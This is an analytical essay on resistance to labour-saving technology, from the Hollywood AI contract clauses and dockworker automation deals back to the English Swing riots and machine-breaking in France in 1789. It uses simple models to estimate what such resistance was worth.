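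The number of writers with earnings kept falling after the strike. The union's western branch found that 27 percent fewer members had earnings in 2025 than at the 2022 peak, according to WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren’t Spinning A Tale This Time*, a brief summary of a report by the trade publication Deadline. TheWrap had reported 6,835 writers with earnings in 2022 and 5,501 in 2023, the year of the strike. If the counts are comparable, about 5,000 had earnings in 2025.

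Workers without the writers' AI clauses suffered about as much. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), quoting The Hollywood Reporter, cites an Otis College study that found a 25 percent fall in Los Angeles entertainment jobs from 2022 to 2025. It also cites a Wall Street Journal estimate of a 30 percent fall since late 2022. These figures include camera crews, drivers and caterers, whose jobs AI could hardly have done. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that the slump was general rather than caused by AI, and that the AI clauses did little to protect writers from it.

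### What the strikes may have cost

The strikes may have made the slump worse. In 2023 writers' earnings fell by $603 million, or about 32 percent, according to TheWrap. The writers were on strike for about 40 percent of the year, so the stoppage alone could account for the loss. Even if they had won everything they asked for, they would have gained only about $343 million a year over the studios' opening offer. It would have taken them nearly two years to earn back the loss, and they settled for less. The strike could still have been worthwhile if it protected pay for many years, but the gains depended on writers having jobs.

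The effect on the number of jobs is less certain. Studios shortened some seasons during the strikes and cancelled some series they had already ordered. They may also have found that they could make do with fewer shows, and the new contracts made each show more expensive. All of this would have pushed studios towards cuts that investors already wanted.

The industry's decline could also cause strikes. In an interview with Elaine Low for the newsletter The Ankler, the economic researcher Patrick Adler said that strikes hit when "the pie is shrinking". If so, strikes and job losses would occur together even if neither had much effect on the other.

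Fewer writers had earnings in 2025 than in 2023, and filming in Los Angeles was still falling in early 2026, though work should have recovered if the strikes had only interrupted it. The end of the streaming boom explains this long decline better than lasting damage from the strikes does, because companies that lost money on too many series had good reason to cut them anyway. The strikes account for much of the drop in the 2023–24 season and probably brought many of the cuts forward by some months, but they are unlikely to explain most of the jobs still missing in 2025.

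### How studios have used AI

Since 2023, film and television producers have used AI mainly for work that the clauses in the writers' and actors' contracts barely cover. Netflix told investors in July 2025 that it had used generative AI to make a shot of a collapsing building in its Argentine series "The Eternaut", and that the shot was finished about ten times faster than it would have been with conventional effects. The writers' contract regulates only written material, and the actors' contract allows visual effects that leave the performance substantially unchanged. Any jobs lost this way would be those of effects artists and set builders.

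AI replicas of actors have appeared within the contracts' rules. La Nación's *Estudios de Hollywood cambiaron perspectiva frente a la IA* describes an AI version of the late Val Kilmer in the film "As Deep as the Grave", whose trailer came out in 2026. The contracts allow this if the actor's representatives consent. Kilmer could not have played the part himself.

Dubbing is a clearer threat to employment. When a studio uses AI to generate an American actor's lines in Spanish in her own voice, a Spanish-speaking dubbing artist loses work. From July 2027 the studio will need the actor's consent, but she has little reason to refuse if she is paid, and the dubbing artist has no say under the contract. The consent rule could therefore help the actor without protecting the dubbing artist's job.

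The British production company Particle6 created Tilly Norwood, who debuted in a short film on social media in 2025. SAG-AFTRA's rules bind only the companies that sign its contracts. The union also has little control over micro-dramas, short vertical series watched on phones. If a major studio starts making many of them, the 2026 deal lets the union ask for talks. If those talks fail, the union may publish advice to performers on what to ask for.

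No arbitration over an AI clause has become public. The WGA's guide, updated in November 2026, lists court briefs, letters and support for new laws among the guild's actions on AI, but no case against a studio for breaking the 2023 terms. Studios may be obeying the rules, or writers may not know when studios break them. The studios meet SAG-AFTRA twice a year to discuss how they use generative AI, but under confidentiality agreements, so outsiders can't tell what the union learns.

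### How much the clauses have held back

The best argument for the clauses is that the feared replacement has not happened. In 2026, after three years of rapid progress in AI, studio sources still called synthetic performers hypothetical. Crabtree-Ireland argues that uncertainty about the rules itself deters studios, because a studio that uses a synthetic performer risks losing in arbitration. Outsiders are unlikely to hear when a studio drops such a plan, so the clauses may have prevented more replacements than are publicly known.

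The studios endured two strikes partly over AI, but that does not show that they planned to use it. They were also resisting the unions' demands for a great deal of money. TheWrap reports that studios have always been reluctant to accept contract language about technology that nobody has used yet. Their refusal in 2023 may have reflected that reluctance more than any plan to replace writers.

The case against crediting the clauses is that studios would have replaced few writers or actors by now even without them. The chatbots of 2023 could not write a usable series, copyright law made fully automated scripts a poor investment, and a studio that cast a synthetic lead risked a public row. When studios wanted to save money on writers, they made fewer shows. On this view, the unions protected credits and pay for those who still had work, while AI moved into effects, dubbing and non-union production.

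This second reading fits the writers' experience better so far. Their clauses have probably saved very few jobs, because AI does not seem to have threatened many in the years we have figures for. A fall in the number of writers per series after 2024 would be a clearer warning, and the staffing minimums would then matter more. Even then, a studio could cut two to five writers from an average staff of eight before reaching a minimum of three to six.

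For extras, the clauses may have slowed displacement. If the Authors Guild is right about what the studios wanted, the studios were ready to scan extras cheaply and reuse the copies, and the technology already worked. Requiring consent and a day's pay made that less attractive. Nobody has published a count of replicas, so the clauses could have preserved many days of work for extras or very few.

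There has been almost no use of synthetic actors for the rule to slow yet. Its first serious test will come when a studio believes that a synthetic actor can play a human role convincingly and save enough money to justify a dispute. An arbitrator would then have to decide what "significant additional value" means, and whether a lower budget counts.

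## What a delay is worth

The clearest successes in the English record were delays. Rioters kept threshing machines out of much of southern England for five to ten years, and the shearmen of the West of England held off finishing machines for perhaps three to eight, but the machines eventually came. People who think resistance fails count these episodes as defeats, while those who think it works count them as victories because a labourer who kept his winter work in 1831 could eat that winter, even if he lost the work later.

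How much a delay is worth depends on how many jobs are left when it begins, and on what people do with the extra years.

### Early and late brakes

A small model shows why timing matters so much. Its numbers are illustrative and describe no real industry. Suppose a new machine could do the work of one million people, and let A be the share of those jobs it has taken so far. Displacement then follows this rule:

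dA/dt = rA(1 − A)

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The first A on the right makes the machine spread faster as more employers adopt it, because the others see that it works and start losing trade to those who use it. The term (1 − A) slows the spread as fewer jobs are left for the machine to replace, and r sets the overall pace. If r is 0.5 a year, the number of displaced workers at first grows by about 65 percent a year. Displacement takes a little over nine years to go from 1 percent to half, and as long again to reach 99 percent.

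Now suppose backlash halves r for four years and then ends. In those four years the machine spreads as far as it would otherwise have spread in two, so from then on every level of displacement comes two years late. The machine still eliminates all the jobs in the end. We can count the benefit in job-years, where one job-year is one job that lasts one year longer.

| Share already displaced when backlash begins | Job-years saved |
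|---|---|
| 1% | 1.97 million |
| 10% | 1.68 million |
| 50% | 0.76 million |
| 90% | 0.13 million |

The same four years of protest save fifteen times as much work at the start as near the end, because a delay can protect only the jobs that still exist. When 1 percent of the jobs have gone, each remaining job lasts about two years longer. When 90 percent have gone, only 100,000 remain, and the delay doesn't help the 900,000 people who have already lost theirs.

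A reduction in displacement is worth more than either delay if it lasts long enough. If backlash held displacement at 80 percent instead of 100, it would save 200,000 jobs every year from then on. The total would exceed the savings from the late delay within eight months and those from the early delay in about ten years.

Protest that slows job displacement early on looks like a failure when it ends. In the case that begins at 1 percent, four years of protest leave only about 43,000 more people in work than there would have been without the protest. The gap then widens without any further protest and peaks at about 245,000 around the tenth year. About 97 percent of the benefit comes after the protest is over, when few people would think to credit the protest for it.

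Late in the process, many people are angry and governments may be willing to act, but few jobs are left to save. The American tariffs came eight years after the surge in Chinese imports had levelled off, and they rank closer to the bottom of the table than the top. The Hollywood writers, who struck before AI had taken many of their jobs, rank near the top.

The model can overstate the value of early backlash because it assumes that employers resume adopting the machine at the old pace when the protest ends. If engineers have kept improving the machine in the meantime, employers may catch up within a few years, and an early delay would lose most of its value because nearly all of its benefit comes later. The model also leaves out the costs of delay, such as more expensive cloth or trade lost to another district.

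### When backlash grows with displacement

So far the backlash has come from outside the model and lasted a fixed time. In a balancing loop, displacement itself provokes the backlash. To represent that, multiply the growth of displacement by (1 − B), where B is the strength of the backlash:

dA/dt = rA(1 − A)(1 − B)

When B is 0, the machine spreads freely. When B is 1, it stops spreading. Backlash in turn moves towards a level that depends on how many people have lost their jobs:

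dB/dt = (kA − B)/T

Here k measures how strongly people eventually react to a given amount of displacement, and T is the lag in their reaction, in years.

If k is below 1, displacement slows but continues until the machine has taken every job, because B stays below 1 even then. With k at 0.5 and a quick response, the machine takes 90 percent of the jobs in about 17 years instead of about 13.5.

If k is 1.25, B reaches 1 when displacement reaches 80 percent, because 1.25 times 0.8 is 1. With a quick response, displacement climbs to 80 percent and stays there. Stronger backlash would stop it sooner, at 50 percent if k were 2.

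A long lag lets displacement overshoot, because the backlash reflects the smaller losses of earlier years. With k still at 1.25 and a lag of five years, displacement passes 80 percent in about year 15 and peaks at about 87 percent. With a lag of ten years, it peaks above 96 percent, so most of the 200,000 jobs that a quick response would have saved disappear.

After the peak, B rises above 1 and displacement falls back towards 80 percent, which requires employers to take machines out and rehire people. Farmers did this in 1830, when crowds were breaking their threshers. A closed furniture factory in North Carolina is much harder to reopen, and where displacement is permanent, the jobs lost in the overshoot do not come back.

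The model's most generous assumption is that people stay angry. Displacement stays at 80 percent only if backlash continues at full strength forever, but displaced workers find other jobs, move away or die, and their children never learn the old trade. As the anger fades, B falls below 1 and the machine starts spreading again. This is probably why the English record shows several delays but no clear lasting reduction in displacement. The model also assumes that workers keep their leverage as they lose their jobs, which may not be true with AI.

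### Staying in a doomed trade

A job-year counts the same whoever works it, but the value of a delay depends a good deal on who that is. A delay does the most good if older workers use it to finish their careers while younger ones learn other work, which is nearly the opposite of what Britain's cotton weavers did.

The early power looms worked so badly that weavers had more than twenty years before the machine began to spread. According to Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Britain had 37,000 handloom weavers in 1780, less than a sixth as many as in 1820. The number grew because mechanised spinning had made yarn cheap and weavers scarce, which raised their weekly pay from 75 pence in 1770 to a peak of 276 pence in 1805. Pay had fallen back to 75 pence by 1830.

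Hand weaving paid well in 1800, so young men had good reason to take it up. But the delay in the power loom's arrival meant that far more people were weaving by hand when it came. If machine-breakers had delayed the loom another ten years, some of the benefit would have gone to new recruits, who would then have had to compete with it too.

### The riots and the vote

A delay also helps if people change the rules before the machines return. The best evidence that an English machine-breaking movement changed national politics concerns the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote and moved parliamentary seats from nearly empty boroughs to growing industrial towns.

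Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether the Swing riots helped the Reform Act of 1832 pass. Most of the riots took place between the general elections of summer 1830 and spring 1831. The 1831 election was in effect a referendum on reform, which the Whigs supported and the Tories opposed. The Whigs and their radical allies won an average of 42.9 percent of the seats in English constituencies in 1830 and 56.6 percent in 1831.

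Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies, an average of between nine and ten. They compared constituencies with many nearby riots to those with few, allowing for earlier Whig support, the local economy, and how far a landowner controlled the seat. Each additional riot was associated with a 0.47 percentage point rise in the Whig share. They calculate that the riots raised the average share to 48.1 percent and describe this increase as about half of the Whig gain, though by their own figures it is closer to two fifths.

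They got larger effects from two other methods. When they matched constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none, the riots accounted for about three quarters of the gain. The other method used walking time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where their source records the first disturbances. The riots spread along the roads, so places further away had fewer of them for reasons that should have had little to do with local politics. Taken literally, this estimate implies that the riots caused a rise of about 24 points in the average constituency, which is more than the whole gain, so the Whigs would have lost ground without them. That seems too large, and distance from Kent may reflect some other regional difference.

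The direction of the effect is more convincing. If riots had simply broken out in constituencies that leaned Whig anyway, they would also predict how those constituencies voted in 1826, 1830 and 1835, but they do not. Aidt and Franck also checked whether voters were rewarding the Whig government for crushing the riots. Whigs did better where courts had passed a greater number of harsh sentences and worse where the government had set up special courts, but allowing for this did not shrink the effect of the riots.

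Aidt and Franck think the riots over threshing machines led prosperous voters to support reform because those voters feared that radicals would turn the labourers into a revolutionary army. Giving the middle classes the vote would deprive that army of leaders. The rioters themselves gained nothing from the reform, since farm labourers still could not vote after 1832. The electorate grew only from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent.

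The riots also mattered at only one stage. The bill had already passed a crucial vote in the House of Commons in March 1831, by 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, found that rural unrest had not swayed members in that vote. Unrest in the towns had some influence, but petitions and peaceful agitation had more. In their earlier article, they say that reform would surely have come without the Swing riots, "but not in 1832".

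The Swing riots delayed the threshing machine and probably hastened a reform. The reform effect did not depend on the delay, because voters were reacting to burning haystacks and would presumably have done so even if every farmer had bought a new thresher the next week. Hastening the reform may have been the riots' largest consequence, larger than the years of hand threshing they saved, though it mostly benefited people other than the rioters.

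### The Poor Law of 1834

In 1834 the reformed Parliament replaced the old Poor Law, a change farm labourers had not asked for. The Victorian Web describes the deterrent workhouse as the main feature of the new system. A man who claimed relief had to enter the workhouse with his whole family, and the rules then separated them. The demand for reform came mainly from landowners in the rural south, where most of the riots had taken place and where the authorities put the new law into effect quickly.

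The riots gave the reformers an argument. Caprettini and Voth note that the parliamentary inquiry that followed largely blamed the unrest on the failings of the Poor Law. But its evidence pointed at least as much to the labour market. Aidt and Franck report that the commission examined the causes of 410 cases and attributed 300 to low wages and unemployment, and the rest to agitators or beer shops.

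Relief was not obviously getting more generous, either. It cost 13 shillings per head of population in 1819 and only 9 or 10 by the early 1830s, according to The Victorian Web. Some of that money had always been hardly generous to labourers. Boyer explains in *Politics and Welfare* that grain farmers used the Poor Law to cut their own costs by laying off much of their workforce in winter and leaving other taxpayers to help feed the men until spring.

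Whigs and Tories already agreed that the Poor Law needed reform, and they might have passed much the same act a few years later without the riots, so it would be too strong to say that the riots caused the new law. Still, the episode is a reason not to assume that a society will use a delay to help the people who won it. In 1830 the labourers had frightened people who could vote, but they had no vote of their own with which to influence what those people did next.

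The new law may even have made farmers more willing to replace men with machines. The old system had given farmers a reason to keep the flail, since they helped pay for the men a machine displaced. Fewer men would claim relief if it meant the workhouse, so displacing them became cheaper. That may have helped threshing machines spread faster after 1835, though farms also needed more labour by then.

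### How long workers waited for the gains

A delay is worth more if conditions are better when it ends. If displaced workers can soon find well-paid work elsewhere, a delay of a few years may be enough. In early industrial Britain, the wait for such work seems to have been much longer.

In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared what British workers produced with what they earned. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent, but the average real wage (what the pay could buy) rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as the pause was ending.

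Allen explains both periods without mentioning unions or votes. New technology made capital more valuable, so the profit rate roughly doubled, from about 10 percent to over 20. Factory owners invested much of their profit. By the middle of the century, capital had grown enough to match the new technology, and from then on wages rose along with output.

On this account, none of the delays that machine-breakers won was nearly long enough. A cropper who lost his job to a shearing frame in 1815 would have had to wait until the 1840s for wages in general to start rising properly. Resistance might even have lengthened the wait if it scared off the investment that eventually raised wages.

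Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, put more weight on power. Their example is the cotton industry, which became one of the largest in Britain while its weavers' real wages did not rise for decades. David Ricardo at first believed that machines would help workers, and Acemoglu and Johnson think he probably changed his mind because of what was happening in textiles.

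Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises wages only when it comes with new tasks that make workers more productive, or with enough extra hiring in related industries. Even then, they add, wages are unlikely to rise if workers "cannot push for their share of productivity growth", so workers also need bargaining power, at work or in politics. According to a summary from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, people will need political and bargaining power to secure a share of what AI produces, even if it creates new tasks for them.

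If this is right, a delay is valuable mainly because it gives workers time to organise. Workers who used ten years to build a union or win the vote could then deal with the machine from a stronger position, but waiting alone would leave workers no better off at the end.

### Whether there were gains to share

Crafts doubts that the early industrial revolution produced large gains for workers to share. He was answering economists who had used the period as a warning about AI, but his argument also applies to the value of a delay. Famous inventions spread slowly and affected only part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed about 13 percent of workers. Output per worker therefore grew by less than 0.4 percent a year between 1770 and 1830, and wages could not have grown much faster for long.

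His figures allow a rough estimate of how much workers lost by lacking power. Between 1770 and 1830, output per worker rose 25 percent and real earnings rose 14 percent. If earnings had kept up with output, the average worker would have been about 9 percent better off in 1830. That loss would matter to a poor family, but it is far smaller than the gap people usually have in mind when they talk about Engels' pause.

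Crafts also disputes that employers took a growing share at workers' expense. He estimates that labour received about 56 percent of national income in 1800 and 59 percent in 1840, while Allen has it falling to 49 percent. Both start from the same money wages and differ mainly over prices. Allen adjusted wages for the cost of what workers bought. To work out labour's share, Crafts adjusted them for the price of what Britain produced, which fell faster because it included exports such as cotton cloth. Measured that way, wages rose almost as much as output per worker between 1770 and 1840. Profits also rose as a share of income, but at the expense of landlords' rents.

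Crafts's measure is the right one for studying how income was divided between workers and employers. But workers' living standards depended on their earnings adjusted for the prices of what they bought, and those did lag behind output until the 1840s.

The timing of the rise in real earnings is evidence against a strong version of the political argument. In Crafts's figures, real earnings rose by 17 percent between 1840 and 1850, far more than in any earlier decade. Hardly any workers could vote then, so the vote cannot have started the rise, though unions may have helped.

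The Swing riots may also have helped indirectly, through politics. They may have frightened voters into supporting the 1832 Reform Act, which gave more power to industrial towns. Aidt and Franck count the repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept food expensive by taxing imported grain, among the reforms that the act arguably set off. If so, the riots may have helped make bread cheaper after the repeal in 1846. Each step is uncertain, and Allen suspects that the Corn Laws made little difference to the long stagnation of wages.

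The national averages matter less to the people who lost work to machines. Handloom weavers' money wages fell by almost three quarters between 1805 and 1830, while the average worker's real earnings rose slightly. Faster productivity growth in the rest of the economy would have helped a weaver only if he could find work there. More bargaining power might not have saved his wage either, since making hand weaving more expensive would have given employers more reason to use power looms. He needed public support while he found other work, and in 1834 Parliament made that support harder to get.

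## Why some governments and employers gave way

Organisation alone did not decide which workers won. The Yorkshire croppers had one of the best craft unions in England but failed to stop the shearing frame, while the farm labourers of 1830 had no union and got farmers to put their threshing machines outside to be smashed. To explain such results, historians and economists have looked at what rulers stood to lose, whether rivals elsewhere kept using the machine, and whether employers could manage without the people resisting it.

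### What a ruler risks

Some rulers ban a new technology even though they could usually allow it and tax the profits. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) attributes this to a "political replacement effect". New industries can weaken the advantages that keep a ruler in power, and a ruler who loses power can no longer collect taxes.

A stripped-down version of their model fits on one line. Let p be the ruler's chance of keeping power if he blocks the technology, q his chance if he allows it, and g the proportion by which it raises his revenue. He blocks it if

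p > q(1 + g)

Suppose a technology would raise a ruler's revenue by 20 percent. For a king with a very firm grip, allowing it might lower his chance of keeping power only from 99 to 95 percent. He allows it, because 0.95 × 1.2 is 1.14, which is more than 0.99. A leader who faces close elections also allows it, because his chance is roughly even either way. A ruler who feels safe now but could fall if society changes blocks it. If his chance would drop from 90 to 60 percent, allowing the technology would give him 0.60 × 1.2, or 0.72, which is less than 0.90.

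Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why Britain and Germany industrialised in the nineteenth century while the rulers of Austria-Hungary and Russia held back. Emperor Francis I of Austria turned down a steam railway because he feared it would bring revolution. Before 1842 Russia had only one short line, from St Petersburg to the tsar's palaces.

Neither of these rulers was giving in to workers. But the model also suggests that a crowd can get a machine banned only if it lowers q without lowering p, which means causing trouble if the machine stays and stopping if it is banned. If the crowd would riot anyway, the ruler has no reason to ban the machine. We should therefore expect backlash to slow adoption where a ruler is insecure and can restore calm by giving up the machine.

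American port policy fits this model poorly. In December 2024 President-elect Donald Trump met the leaders of the East Coast dockworkers' union and issued a strong statement against port automation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. Automated cranes did not threaten his hold on office, and under the model, leaders in a country with competitive elections have little reason to block a technology. The model omits the possibility that a politician opposes a machine because doing so is popular and he loses little by it.

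### When the state wanted the machines

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Carl Benedikt Frey, who also co-wrote the study of robots and the 2016 election, argues that for centuries European rulers had little to gain from labour-saving machines and much to fear from the workers those machines displaced. According to tradition, Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for his knitting frame in 1589 out of concern for hand knitters.

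In the eighteenth century, the British government had more reason than before to protect machinery. Merchants and manufacturers had gained influence in Parliament, and the country increasingly depended on manufacturing for its trade and for the money to fight its wars. In 1769 Parliament made destroying a mill punishable by death. After crowds wrecked cotton machines across Lancashire in 1779, the county's magistrates resolved at Preston that the machines had caused the riots, but that destroying them would only drive them abroad and harm British trade. The same reasoning helps explain why the government later sent so many soldiers against the Luddites.

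If Frey is right, backlash should be most effective against machines that contribute little to exports or war. The threshing machine was one of these. English farmers sold their wheat at home, where the Corn Laws protected them from imports, so a farmer who gave up his thresher did not lose customers to French growers. Local magistrates could advise farmers to give in without worrying much about the balance of trade.

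But ministers after 1789 also feared revolution, which gave them a separate reason to crush any riot, whatever its target. Trade and the fear of revolution both favoured repression, so we can't tell from the British record which mattered more.

France is harder for Frey to explain. The country was falling behind, and its government had paid to bring in English machines and mechanics. Yet when crowds attacked the machines in 1789, officials in several towns gave way.

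### Guilds and the next town

Before any of this, European craftsmen had a more orderly way to keep machines out, through guilds, which controlled who could practise a trade in a town and how. Desmet and Parente attribute the guilds' decline to the size of markets, whereas economic historians have commonly held that guilds declined once people saw the harm they did.

Their argument starts with the fixed cost of a new technology, which a firm recovers only if it sells enough. For example, a machine might cost £2,000 a year and save £1 on every bolt of cloth, while skilled weavers would lose 40 pence in earnings on each bolt.

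| Bolts sold a year | Owner's gain | Weavers' loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | none | none | Nobody wants the machine, so nobody needs to block it |
| 2,500 | £500 | £1,000 | The weavers have more at stake and keep it out |
| 5,000 | £3,000 | £2,000 | The owner has more at stake and brings it in |

So guilds should be rare in small markets, common in medium-sized ones and rare again in large ones. Desmet and Parente found this rise and fall in records of Italian guilds from the fourteenth to the nineteenth century. The evidence is suggestive at best, because governments abolished many Italian guilds by decree in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, partly under French rule, which would have reduced their number whatever the size of the markets. Guilds also did many things besides blocking machines.

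The number of towns competing in a market may matter more than the market's total size. A guild whose members are a region's only suppliers can ban a machine and pass the cost on to customers. If a mechanised town competes for the same customers, the guild faces the same problem that defeated the croppers, and some of its own members will want the machine too. If this explanation is right, backlash should work where customers cannot easily buy elsewhere, or where the resisters control every place that competes.

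English towns sometimes held out longer than this suggests. Horn reports that an attack on machinery in Leicester in 1787 seems to have discouraged mechanised spinning there for a generation. Leicester was a stocking town, and its hosiers could presumably buy yarn spun elsewhere, so keeping out the spinning machine need not have ruined them. Horn also says that the gig mill returned to the West Country after 1815, which would mean the Wiltshire shearmen delayed it by around thirteen years, rather than the three to eight that other accounts suggest. But the district was rapidly losing ground to Yorkshire during that time.

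Competition can also increase the backlash it is expected to overcome. A commercial treaty of 1786 opened France to cheap English textiles, which gave French manufacturers more reason than ever to mechanise. But the treaty also helped put large numbers of people out of work just as the new machines were spreading at a record rate.

### France in 1789

On 14 July 1789, as crowds in Paris stormed the Bastille, 200 to 300 woollen workers from Darnétal broke through a line of royal troops guarding the bridges into the industrial suburbs of Rouen, in Normandy. They burned or smashed the English-style machines they found. By October, crowds in the area had destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies, including nearly all those the French had recently bought in Britain or copied from English models.

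Spinners defending their trade were only some of those involved. Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France*, a shorter essay by Horn, gives the occupations of 182 people arrested in Normandy that summer. Fewer than a third worked in textiles. The largest group was farm day labourers, and sixteen were soldiers, which probably worried officials who were counting on the army.

The clearest case of surrender is Troyes, a textile city in Champagne. On 9 September a crowd murdered the mayor, Claude Huez, during a food riot. Placards put up beforehand had complained about food and accused him of favouring machines. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning, even though the ban would put at least 800 people out of work. Over the following months, several leading firms quietly dropped their plans to buy spinning machines of the kind Richard Arkwright had developed in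 England. The most optimistic manufacturers turned to weaving fine cottons by hand from yarn made elsewhere, and others moved into linen, which needed no new machinery. When some manufacturers tried to introduce spinning jennies in 1791, hundreds of women spinners gathered in protest and stopped them.

Officials in other towns drew similar conclusions. In December 1789 Yvetot, in Normandy, was advised to support linen over cotton for the same reason as Troyes. In 1792 officials in Amiens agreed to stop spending public money on workshops that used new machines.

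Horn concludes that most French textile manufacturers put off mechanising until the Consulate, Napoleon's government from 1799 to 1804, because they no longer trusted the state to protect them. British manufacturers trusted their government to do so. After crowds destroyed his spinning jennies in Lancashire in the 1760s, James Hargreaves moved to Nottinghamshire, a county already known for attacks on machinery. Jacques Sauvade, who made forks with water-powered machines in Saint-Étienne, tried to placate a crowd in 1789 by handing two essential rollers to the mayor, but the crowd still wrecked his workshop. He moved his business to Mirecourt, in eastern France, where the local metalworkers accepted machines. The fork trade flourished there and died out around Saint-Étienne.

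Horn cites two historians who disagree, Charles Ballot and Frank Manuel. Both thought that workers' hostility did not seriously obstruct the adoption of machines in France. The authorities sometimes used force, and in Rouen they hanged six rioters and aimed cannon at the roads from the suburbs. A decree of 1791 promised compensation to owners, though Sauvade, who had invested 5,000 livres, received 1,500. Revolution, war and shortages of raw materials would also have discouraged investment even if workers had broken no machines.

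The Troyes manufacturers blamed the riots, but in a petition for public money, where riots were a better excuse than poor prospects. The ban of September 1789 is more convincing evidence because the city imposed it the day after the murder, more than two years before France went to war. Fear of the crowd probably kept spinning machines out of Troyes for several years. The effect of that fear on France as a whole is much harder to separate from the effects of everything else that went wrong in the 1790s.

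Events after Napoleon's fall support Horn's emphasis on the state. Between 1816 and 1821, workers in a few southern wool towns attacked new shearing machines. They broke two, worth 20,000 francs each, but manufacturers kept installing the machines. French workers still disliked machinery, but the government was no longer in danger of collapse.

Fear of revolution can't be the whole explanation. In 1785, four years before the Revolution, metalworkers in Saint-Étienne began driving out foreigners who brought new methods, and the town council backed them. Sauvade claimed that some local merchants approved of the attack on his workshop because his machines threatened their position. Employers who expect a new machine to help a competitor more than it helps them have a reason to let a crowd attack it.

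### Dockworkers and the machines they sold or refused

Dockworkers have power because their work is tied to a place. A cotton mill can open in another county, but cargo bound for New York has to come ashore somewhere near New York. A union that controls every port on a coast can therefore halt most of the coast's trade by striking.

If backlash works because of this kind of bottleneck, adoption should slow where employers cannot operate without the workers resisting it or replace them quickly. American dockworkers have been in that position on both coasts, and the two groups have used it very differently.

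The West Coast longshoremen's union, led by Harry Bridges, agreed in 1960 to let employers mechanise and gave up work rules such as those requiring oversized gangs and unnecessary handling of cargo. In return, the employers promised about $29 million over five and a half years. They also agreed not to lay off fully registered men because of the new methods, and to guarantee a minimum income if machines reduced the available work. Men who retired at 65 with 25 years' service received $7,920.

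Cargo handled per hour of work rose sharply, at first largely because the old rules had gone. Traffic grew so fast, partly because of the Vietnam War, that employers never had to pay out the income guarantee during the first agreement. Casual workers, who got few of the guarantees, did less well. The union used its strong leverage to win a share of the savings, so the agreement made mechanisation easier. In 2008 the union also accepted the employers' right to automate terminals.

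Automated terminals now operate at Los Angeles and Long Beach. According to S&P Global, Harold Daggett, president of the East Coast union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), has shown dockworkers a video that puts the resulting job losses at about 600. That figure comes from a campaign against automation, so it is best treated as a claim. The terminals are evidence against the simplest version of the bottleneck explanation, because they opened on a coast where a single union could shut every major port.

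Daggett's union at first declared that it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, in which machines do part of a job and people do the rest. It struck for three days in October 2024. Estimates of the workforce vary with who is counted. Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025) reports 45,000 strikers, while FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* reports 24,000 container workers under the new contract.

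The strikers returned to work after employers offered a 62 percent raise over six years, which takes top hourly pay from $39 to $63. The two sides settled the dispute over automation in January 2025. In February, nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the contract, which runs until 30 September 2030.

The contract bans full automation but gives ports more room to introduce other new technology if they also hire workers. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that employers must add one job for each semi-automated crane, including those already in use. Even with the added job, each crane needs fewer workers than it would without the technology. In New Jersey, the new workers will maintain the equipment rather than drive it.

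The rule is more likely to save some jobs at each port than to stop the Port of Virginia from buying more cranes. The port had 116 semi-automated cranes and planned to add 36. One worker on $63 an hour for 2,000 hours costs $126,000 a year before overtime and benefits, so 36 workers, one for each new crane, would cost about $4.5 million a year. That is a substantial sum, but each crane costs millions to buy and lasts for decades.

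The 2018 contract already prohibited fully automated terminals. The *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025), signed by the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), the employers' group, keeps the 2018 terms in force except where it changes them. In 2024 the union defended this limit and won extra jobs on the machines it could not keep out.

The employers argue that the machines create work. Most ports have no spare land, so they can handle more cargo only by stacking containers more densely. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that could handle only 775,000 containers with traditional equipment and nearly doubled its volume with modern cranes. If each container then needed 30 percent less labour, a terminal handling 90 percent more containers would still employ about a third more people.

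That could easily happen at one terminal, but it would help dockworkers as a group less if the extra containers came from other ports, which would then lose jobs. The employers' figure also measures how much cargo can pass through a site, so on its own it does not show that automation unloads ships faster or lets each worker handle more.

### When backlash has the best chance

Governments and employers are more likely to give way under three conditions: the work is hard to move, the authorities fear disorder more than they want the technology, and the employer still needs the people who are resisting. The judgements in this table are rough.

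| Resisters | Could the work move easily? | Did the authorities fear disorder more than they wanted the technology? | Did employers still need them? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand spinners in Troyes, 1789 | Yes | Yes | Mostly not | City banned the machines; major investment resumed about ten years later |
| Farm labourers, 1830 | No | Many local magistrates did; the government did not | Yes, at harvest | Delay of five to ten years where riots were widespread |
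| Croppers facing large mills, 1812 | Yes | No | Less and less | Little or no delay |
| American factory workers, 2000s | Yes | No | No | No clear gain in jobs from later tariffs |
| East Coast dockworkers, 2024 | No | There was little disorder to fear, but the president-elect took their side | Yes | Full automation barred until 2030; semi-automation spreads |

The spinners of Troyes had only one of the three conditions in their favour and still won a long delay, so a frightened government can be enough while its fear lasts. The dockworkers had much more in their favour and still had to accept semi-automated cranes. Five well-known cases can't show how much each condition matters, especially since people remember them partly because of how they ended.

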